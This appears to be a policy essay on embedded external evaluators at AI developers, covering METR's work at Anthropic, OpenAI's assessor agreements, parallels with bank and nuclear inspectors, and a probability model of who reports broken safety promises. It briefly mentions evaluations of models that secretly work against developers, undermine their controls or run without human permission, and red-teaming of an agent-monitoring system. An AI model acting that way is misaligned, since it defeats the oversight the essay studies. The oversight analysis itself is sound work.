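Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a more technical reason for working inside a company. Apollo tests whether AI systems secretly work against their developers. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models a company uses only internally, and many depend on its procedures, such as whether its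 monitoring covers everywhere a model runs. For example, 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without the biological-weapons filters, but someone who tested only the public product would have found the filters working.

Karpf (2026) criticized the proposal in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioning whether the AI industry should police itself at all and pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. These objections are a reason to care about who chooses embedded evaluators and who can remove them, though they don't make embedding evaluators a bad idea.

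AI executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the end of September. According to Anthropic's summary, the companies promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording could cover a team with its own desks and logins, or an accountant who reads selected documents for a week.

By November, Amodei wanted federal legislation that included embedded evaluators. The other four principles he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) were risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower overall pace of development. A legal duty would matter to a rival because a developer that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

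### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that it had started giving employee-like access to six people from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they received company equipment and workspace, and could use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

METR had worked inside Anthropic before, on a smaller scale. In a three-week exercise that METR described in March 2026, one of its staff attacked part of the system the company uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

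Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It expects evaluators to have technical expertise and hold no shares in the company they assess. It was also working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

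Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. EconoTimes described this power as covering certain sensitive findings, but according to METR's account of its first assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

The difference matters in the March example. Both dates are non-public, and until somebody publishes it, so is the fact that the company broke its promise. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have METR remove all three, and METR could then say only that it had reached an important conclusion it could not share. Anthropic would look terrible if it did this, which offers some protection, but a clause barring the company from ever redacting the existence of a breach would be better.

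### METR's first assessment

METR published its first report under the new arrangement on November 5. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had started a month before Amodei's essay and had two weeks left when Anthropic announced their access.

The team did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

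METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

This was a good test of Amodei's larger plan, because an agreement to limit the rate of progress would require someone to measure that rate from inside. It was not a general check on whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

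#### What Anthropic removed

METR opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by stating that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

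That is a respectable reason. If a technique has doubled one company's rate of progress, publishing it could help every other company go faster, which is the opposite of what Amodei proposed. But an embedded evaluator most needs to convince other AI developers, and competition is why a company like OpenAI both needs the evidence and can't be shown it.

As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any of its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that the table and the notes in its text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

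Because METR has the right to say when important evidence has been left out of a report, readers can assume that nothing important is missing unless METR has said so. Otherwise, a reader who found no worrying evidence couldn't tell whether there was none or the company had removed it. This still relies on METR's judgement of what is important, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

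A harder problem is that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about it. Readers have to trust METR to interpret the evidence well as well as report it accurately, and other experts might dispute its interpretation if they could see the material. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic could let a second organisation read the same evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR.

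#### What METR could add

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, so it could compare what the company told the public with what the company believed. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found a speed-up of more than twofold plausible.

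METR found from the private figures that one leading indicator was 1.97 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's public wording was "less than two", and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.4. Only someone with both versions and permission to write about the difference could have corrected that impression.

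In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Many readers believed METR despite the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the assessment had led many people to expect faster progress, though he added that it matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. People more readily believe a witness who confirms what they already suspect, and METR has not yet had to persuade a sceptical rival that Anthropic is moving more slowly than it appears to be.

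### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor has a defined subject and receives the access OpenAI considers necessary to assess it.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limit on what the public learns |
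|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
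| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as OpenAI trains it | Researchers who use Goodfire's own tools for analysing models | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication as the work goes on |

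Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, and they may well do so, which suggests that the accord requires little.

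Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and reviews and approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the equipment.

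If the March breach happened at OpenAI, these limits would determine who could tell the public. Transluce could not publish results about the new model while OpenAI used it only internally. An employee might mention the breach to someone from Apollo, but to report it publicly, Apollo would need either formal confirmation from OpenAI or its own proof, such as the access log. If OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) indicates that Apollo could still explain publicly how the limits had affected its work. METR might never find the breach, because its first assessment covers a single training run.

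The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a remark over lunch shouldn't become a published finding. But it also gives the company a say over testimony that might contradict its own account. The rule is least harmful when evaluators can open the underlying records, because they can then treat the remark as a lead and check it against those records. OpenAI's assessors can open only some of them.

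OpenAI's terms are better in one respect than what Anthropic has announced for METR. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so a finding the public never sees could still reach people who can delay a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions directly to the committee. OpenAI promises not to ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

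Goodfire is the least suited to be a witness. Its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug a training run, which Mowshowitz compared to contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but it is awkward for an evaluator to judge a company that might one day want to buy it.

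### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, and Anthropic compared METR's team to resident bank examiners. The US government keeps examiners inside the largest banks and inspectors at every nuclear power plant. These officials may work much as METR's team does from day to day, but their legal position is very different.

| | Resident bank examiner | Resident nuclear inspector | METR's team at Anthropic |
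|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | The law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath | Federal rules have long required immediate access equal to a regular plant employee's | An agreement with the company |
| Time limit | Lead examiners at the largest banks normally move on after five years | Normally at most seven years at one plant | None in law |
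| Who can remove them | The regulator | The regulator | METR, or Anthropic by ending the access |
| What a bad finding can lead to | Orders to change practices, fines or removal of managers | Fines or an order to shut the reactor | A published report |

The nuclear rule gives inspectors access close to the "employee-like access" that AI companies now offer, except that a plant operator can't withdraw it. The operator must also provide free office space, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. An AI developer could adopt the ban on warnings at no cost.

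International nuclear inspectors are in a weaker position because a government that admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can reject individuals. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the most experienced ones. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff is meant to screen out security risks and conflicts of interest, but a company could use such a right to keep out the evaluators who had asked the best questions before. Publishing the number of people a company had rejected, as Transluce plans to do with refused access requests, would discourage this.

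Legal power has not protected bank examiners from capture by the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. Beim interviewed its staff and reported in 2009 that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

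Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 and denied that the finding was the reason. She sued, but a judge dismissed the case on legal grounds without settling whose account was right. If Segarra's account is accurate, her own employer removed her over the finding, so the bank did not need the power to do so. Junior staff at an outside evaluator therefore need protection from their own managers as well as from the developer.

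On-site examiners can also miss problems. Dozens of them were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the relevant portfolio's results out of its routine reports to its regulator. The examiners were legally entitled to the figures but hadn't known to ask for them.

American law limits the temptation of a future job at the bank being examined by barring senior examiners from working there for a year after they leave the government. OpenAI's protocols also provide for cooling-off periods and for assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. These safeguards matter in AI because there are few experts, and developers can pay them far more than a nonprofit can.

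### How independent is METR?

METR has been unusually open about the pressures on it. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. However, each could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. If one of the four had done so, the public might have read a report on three companies and never learned that a fourth had taken part.

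METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its work. It had offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and had set "a relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards in future.

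Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary good practice. The reluctance to contest redactions and make comparisons is more worrying. Under Amodei's plan, rival labs would want to know whether one of them was moving faster than the others. METR works at several of these labs and is one of the few organisations that could tell them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks meaningful independence, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The article quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

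This criticism is harder to dismiss because Anthropic itself bars the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having close personal relationships with its staff. METR's statement refers only to "some" of its staff and to AI companies in general, so it doesn't show that any particular reviewer broke this rule. METR could publish a declaration from each person who works on a report.

METR's published work is the best answer to the charge of dependence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and framing, and noted its own earlier research on how poorly people judge such things. Anthropic afterwards gave METR deeper access, and METR then published the awkward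 comparison between the public and private versions of the August report. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably not have published either the criticism or the comparison.

These disagreements caused Anthropic fairly little trouble, though. In November METR still agreed that the risk was low, and neither review stopped a release. The harder test will come if METR concludes, a few days before a planned model launch, that a risk is high.

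METR also depends on the companies less for money than for access. According to its funding update, it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford a larger team at Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people could study one question in eleven weeks, but they could hardly have checked every commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy as well.

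Money doesn't address Gyges's point about authority. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and the legislation Amodei wants doesn't exist. Until it does, a developer could at least promise to give an evaluator several months' notice before ending its access, and to let it publish a final report in that time. A company that wanted to end access to hide something would then have to announce the decision while the evaluator still had access.

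Access to several developers also creates a security problem, because anyone who broke into METR might get secrets from more than one of them. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. In February, it had published its general approach to protecting confidential information.

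The usual way to limit such damage is to stop the evaluator's teams from sharing what they learn at different developers. If METR did this with its teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, it would create compartments inside METR. Suppose each company promised to stop training above a certain size, and each told METR that the other had broken the promise first. Each METR team might then hold only half the evidence. The developers would have to agree in advance that one person at METR could read both teams' files.

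## Can a few witnesses replace broad employee visibility?

A company that uses compliance officers, auditors or embedded evaluators as witnesses relies on a few well-informed people. It could instead let hundreds of employees see enough to notice a broken promise themselves, but this would spread sensitive information more widely. Which works better depends on how likely people in each group are to recognise a breach and, if they do, to report it.

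### The chance that somebody reports

Let v be the chance that a person sees enough to recognise a particular breach, and r the chance that they then report it. That person reports with probability v × r and stays silent with probability 1 − v × r. If people act independently, multiplying everyone's chance of silence gives the chance that nobody reports. The chance that at least one person does is therefore:

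P = 1 − ∏(1 − v·r)

The symbol ∏ is an instruction to multiply together the terms for everyone in the group.

An imaginary company has three officers who act as designated witnesses and 200 other employees. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured them at an AI company. Each officer has a 90% chance of recognising a breach because of their wide access, but only a 30% chance of reporting it once they do, because a report could damage their career. The chance that a given officer reports the breach is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the officers act independently, the chance that at least one of the three reports it is 1 − 0.73³, or about 0.61.

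Each of the other employees has a 2% chance of seeing enough and a 10% chance of then reporting, so each has a 0.2% chance of doing both. With 200 such employees, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%, which is higher than the chance for a single officer.

### When witnesses fall silent together

The formula applies only if each person's silence is independent of everyone else's, which is unlikely for three officers in the same department. Suppose that 40% of the time a single act of pressure, such as a threat to close the department, silences all three. Their chance of reporting falls to 0.6 × 0.61, or about 0.37. If the threat doesn't affect the other employees, the chance of a report from either group is 1 − (0.63 × 0.67), or about 0.58.

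Hiring more officers would be an expensive way to get the same result. Ten officers under the same shared pressure would reach only 0.57, and no number of them could exceed 0.60. Giving each officer a different boss helps a little when there are three officers. If pressure still silences each of them 40% of the time, but independently, they reach 0.41 instead of 0.37. With ten officers the gain is much larger, from 0.57 to 0.83.

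Employees aren't independent either, especially in a company with compartments. Suppose that in four out of five breaches the evidence is too divided for any ordinary employee to recognise the breach, and that in the fifth each employee has a 10% chance of recognising it. Each employee's average chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of them reports falls from 0.33 to 0.17. A stern warning to all staff about leaks could also simultaneously make everyone less willing to report. In a large group, each person may assume that somebody else has already spoken.

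The table uses the simpler case again and varies only the employees' chance of seeing enough. The chance for the three officers, who are under shared pressure, stays at 0.37.

| Each employee's chance of seeing enough | 200 employees alone | Employees and officers together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The employees do better than the pressured officers once each employee has about a 2.3% chance of seeing enough. If the officers were under no shared pressure, that threshold would be about 4.7%. Under strict compartments, the employees contribute almost nothing. The March example belongs near the top of the table because someone had to know both dates to recognise the breach.

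### Who exposed corporate frauds

The best evidence on who speaks up in practice comes from research on fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, along with some other weak cases. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud.

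In about 30% of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders or employees exposed the other 152 cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%. In an earlier draft, Dyck and colleagues reported that people with an explicit mandate discovered only 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened American corporate governance, and slightly over half afterwards.

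These figures count against relying only on people whose job is to look for fraud, but they don't support relying only on employees either, since employees also missed most of the frauds. Dyck and colleagues may also have credited the wrong people for some discoveries. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, they would have credited the reporter.

The change after 2002 is encouraging for designated witnesses. The share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24% after reforms gave them more responsibility for finding fraud and had independent directors hire them. Employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, even though the new law protected whistleblowers from dismissal. So many rules changed at once that nobody can say which mattered, but the auditors' performance could evidently improve.

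Employees had good reasons to keep quiet. Among whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Employees also exposed fewer frauds in industries with more layers of management. Compartments might have a similar effect, though a company can have many compartments and few layers of management, or the reverse.

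Above all, the sample leaves out every fraud that stayed hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Their estimate relies on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, when journalists, investors and new auditors scrutinized its former clients unusually closely. If those clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies, as earlier research suggested, the extra frauds found among them indicate how many normally stay hidden. Even a third is probably too high, because the extra scrutiny can't have found every fraud.

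Suppose companies commit 300 frauds and 100 come to light, 17 of them through employees. Employees have exposed 17% of the known frauds but less than 6% of the total. The other 200 may have stayed hidden because no employee saw enough (a low v in the formula) or because dozens did and said nothing (a low r). More access would address the first problem and more protection the second, but a company can't tell which it needs from a sample of exposed frauds.

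### Tips, audits and hotlines

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, management review 13% and external audit 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the frauds, more than internal audit did.

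Internal audit is still useful because it may deter frauds that would otherwise appear in the survey, and someone has to investigate the tips. But tips and internal audit are both slow. Frauds found by either method had typically lasted 12 months. At the release pace Gomez and colleagues estimated, an AI developer could release three major models in that time. Automated transaction monitoring caught frauds after a median of seven months, but it caught only 3% of them.

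ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had recently finished investigating, and required them to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey therefore leaves out undetected and unsolved frauds, and many small ones. It probably also misses problems that a manager noticed and fixed without calling an examiner, which would make routine supervision look less useful than it is.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal hotline reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, counting reports whether or not they uncovered anything. The data came from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's hotline. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and to pay less when they did face them.

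Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, gave figures from an earlier stage of the research. Companies whose use of their reporting systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Managers may have heard about problems early enough to fix them, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch also found that companies whose managers were more powerful relative to shareholders used their hotlines less, which fits the second explanation too.

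The study covers only companies that bought their hotline from the same supplier, and its data may miss complaints that employees made in person. A company that hides its misconduct well may have few reports and few lawsuits, and would look healthy. Still, an absence of reports should give a board little reassurance.

### How far a broken safety promise resembles fraud

Fraud is deliberate, and Dyck and colleagues argue that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. The March breach was an accident, and nobody knew about it until a tester happened to talk to a programmer. The figures on tips therefore probably overstate how often employees would catch an accidental breach. They are a better guide to deliberate concealment, such as when a team runs a test three times and tells the board only about the pass.

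Fraud also leaves traces that outsiders can find. Customers supplied 21% of the tips in ACFE's survey and vendors 11%, presumably often because they had lost money or received a strange invoice. Short sellers study company accounts for signs of trouble. A late safety test costs customers nothing and never appears in the accounts, so outsiders are less likely to notice it and an AI company depends more on witnesses among its own staff.

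Another difference is that everyone knows theft is wrong, whereas an employee can recognise a broken safety promise only if they know what was promised. Specialised subjects also seem to attract few hotline reports. American law requires listed companies to have a channel for concerns about accounting, yet accounting and financial matters made up 0.7% of the reports Stubben and Welch studied. Harassment, discrimination and other personnel matters made up 54.9%. An AI developer could easily receive many hotline reports but none about its safety tests.

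### The case for relying on a few

The main argument for relying on a few witnesses is secrecy. A company would have to show 200 employees more information to move them from the 2% row of the table to the 5% row, and each additional reader could leak it.

That is a good argument against showing everyone the test results, but employees can check many promises without seeing anything so sensitive. The company could keep an internal page listing each model, the tests its safety framework requires, and whether they are finished. On March 3 a programmer could have looked up the new model and seen that a test was still running. The page would reveal that an unreleased model exists, so the company could show each entry only to people who already work with that model.

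Officers also have an advantage in expertise. Unlike most employees, they can learn how the company has interpreted a commitment before and whether a trial among programmers counts as "use". On technical questions, though, employees may have the advantage. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic methods for getting the best performance out of a model. The people who ran those tests were probably better placed to notice this than an officer who read the results.

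Employees will also raise false alarms. If each of 200 employees makes one mistaken report every ten years, the company receives 20 a year. If the company commits one real breach a year, and there is a 33% chance that employees report it, there will be about 60 mistaken reports for each correct one. If an officer can settle a typical report in a day, the 20 mistaken reports take about four working weeks a year, which is a modest amount of work for a company that promises to prevent catastrophes. The greater danger is that the officer stops reading reports carefully after 50 false alarms.

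A named officer also has a clear duty to act, while other employees can decide that the matter is somebody else's business. The rise in auditors' detections after 2002 suggests that such duties can matter. But appointing an officer may lead colleagues to relax, as may have happened at the banks that took on more risky derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. A company that names an officer should therefore tell everyone else that they are still expected to speak up.

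### The case against

If one executive can silence all three officers a company relies on, the company has a single point of failure. The collusion model in an earlier section showed that officers who bargain separately are harder to bribe than a group that bargains together. Giving three officers separate bosses adds little, though, because each officer remains as easy to silence as before, so protecting each one from pressure matters more. Outside evaluators are more independent than officers with separate bosses because the company doesn't employ them.

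Officers also depend on tips, often from employees, and the 90% chance of recognising a breach assumed that they knew where to look. If employees knew too little to offer leads and each officer's chance of recognising a breach fell to 50%, the combined chance for three officers would fall from 0.61 to 0.39 even without shared pressure. With shared pressure, it would fall to 0.23. Registers and automatic comparisons of logs can replace some tips, especially about simple matters such as dates, but they are less likely to replace a colleague who says that everyone on the team thinks a test is too easy.

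Broad visibility may also prevent breaches. A manager can perhaps predict what three officers will check, but not which of 200 people will notice something odd. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) found that misreporting fell significantly at companies after whistleblowers accused them, compared with similar companies, and stayed lower for at least two years. This supports the point only indirectly, because those companies were reacting to an actual accusation, and perhaps to the investigation that followed, rather than to the number of people who might accuse them.

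The last objection is that outsiders would lose a source of evidence. When many employees could contradict a company's public claims, the fact that none does is evidence in the company's favour. The rival in the previous section thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is breaking its promise. If there is a 33% chance that at least one of 200 employees would speak publicly about a breach, and nobody makes false accusations, their silence lowers the rival's estimate to 0.3 × 0.67 ÷ (0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7), or about 22%. An all-clear from the company's own officer lowered it only to 27%. If nobody outside the compliance office could have known about a breach, the other employees' silence gives the rival no evidence.

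Many employees would report only inside the company, and confidentiality agreements would hold back others, so the effect is smaller in practice. But outsiders value what ordinary staff know. *When Employees Speak Up*, a study of shareholder lawsuits, notes that lawyers increasingly turn to former employees for inside evidence of fraud. The best argument for relying on a few witnesses is that an embedded evaluator can give credible testimony while far fewer people see the secrets, but evaluators, like compliance officers, need someone to tell them where to look.

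### Employees report fragments and an officer joins them

A company can rely on both employees and compliance officers. Employees can report what they see, even when it proves nothing by itself, and an officer with access to every compartment can find the rest of the evidence.

In the March example, a programmer who receives the new model on March 3 asks the officer whether it has finished its biology test. The programmer accuses nobody and reveals no secret. The officer opens the evaluation log, sees that the test is still running, and asks the tools team to withdraw the model. The company has still broken its promise, but for an afternoon instead of a week. A tester could have prompted the same check by asking whether anyone was using the model yet.

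An officer who can open records across teams needs fewer questions from employees. Suppose there are 20 programmers and 20 testers, and each has a 5% chance of sending such a question. The chance that at least one programmer asks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and it is the same for the testers. An officer who could only compare what people sent in would need a question from each team, which has a 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%, chance of happening. An officer who can open the other team's records needs a question from only one team, which has an 87% chance of happening.

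Some evidence suggests that incomplete reports are worth having. In the Harvard Business Review article *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, Welch and Stubben (2020) wrote that second-hand reports were more useful on average than first-hand ones for preventing lawsuits and fines. People tend to report minor grievances, such as a broken thermostat, first-hand, while second-hand reports are more likely to concern a colleague's serious misconduct. Reports with few details were also particularly useful. Compliance officers explained that some employees send a vague message to find out who will answer, then tell the whole story once they trust that person.

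An investigator who discards vague reports would therefore lose some of the best ones. But these findings come from ordinary companies, where the employee often knows more than they put in their first message. In a company with compartments, the programmer may have nothing to add, so the officer has to find the remaining facts.

The design still depends on the officer. If pressure stops the officer from acting on 40% of the questions, the 87% falls to 52%. The company could reduce this risk by automatically copying every question to a second person whom somebody else appointed, such as a trustee's investigator. It should also tell the board how many questions are still unanswered, including informal ones, which Anthropic's updates to its directors need not mention.

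A collection of information fragments from every compartment would also attract spies, so employees should send the officer only names, dates and a short description. The officer can then look up anything sensitive where it is already kept.

People who report fragments of information also need protection. California's new whistleblower rules may not protect a programmer who only has a question, so the company would have to promise in its own policy not to punish anyone for asking, even when there is an innocent explanation.

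### What employees must still know

This only works if employees know what the company has promised. Developers publish their safety frameworks, but few programmers will read a long policy document and remember the relevant line. A short list for each job would be more useful. The programmers' list might include the rule that nobody may use a new model until its biology test is finished, and the contractors' list might include the filters that should always be on. If Anthropic had given the 50,000 people on its feedback platforms a harmless way to test the filters, one of them might have noticed the gap long before April 2026.

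Employees also need to know where to send a question. Stubben and Welch found that many executives wanted to receive no reports, and pointed out that this is easy to achieve by not telling employees about the hotline. Managers need to know the route too, or they might answer the question with a guess. In ACFE's survey, whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor (32%).

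Training may help less than its advocates hope. In ACFE's survey, 71% of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud had received fraud training, but 67% of the organisations provided it. Allowing for that, such tips were only about 1.2 times as common where employees had training. ACFE says trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit one, but that figure only compares the 71% with the 29% who had no training. A developer should check whether its own training produces more questions, for example by introducing it in some teams before others.

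Finally, employees have to know that the officer exists and has access to the other compartments. Otherwise, a programmer who holds half the evidence may reasonably conclude that it is useless on its own and keep it to themselves. The officer should answer each question, if only to say that the check is finished and whether anything had to change, because an employee who never gets a reply is unlikely to ask again.
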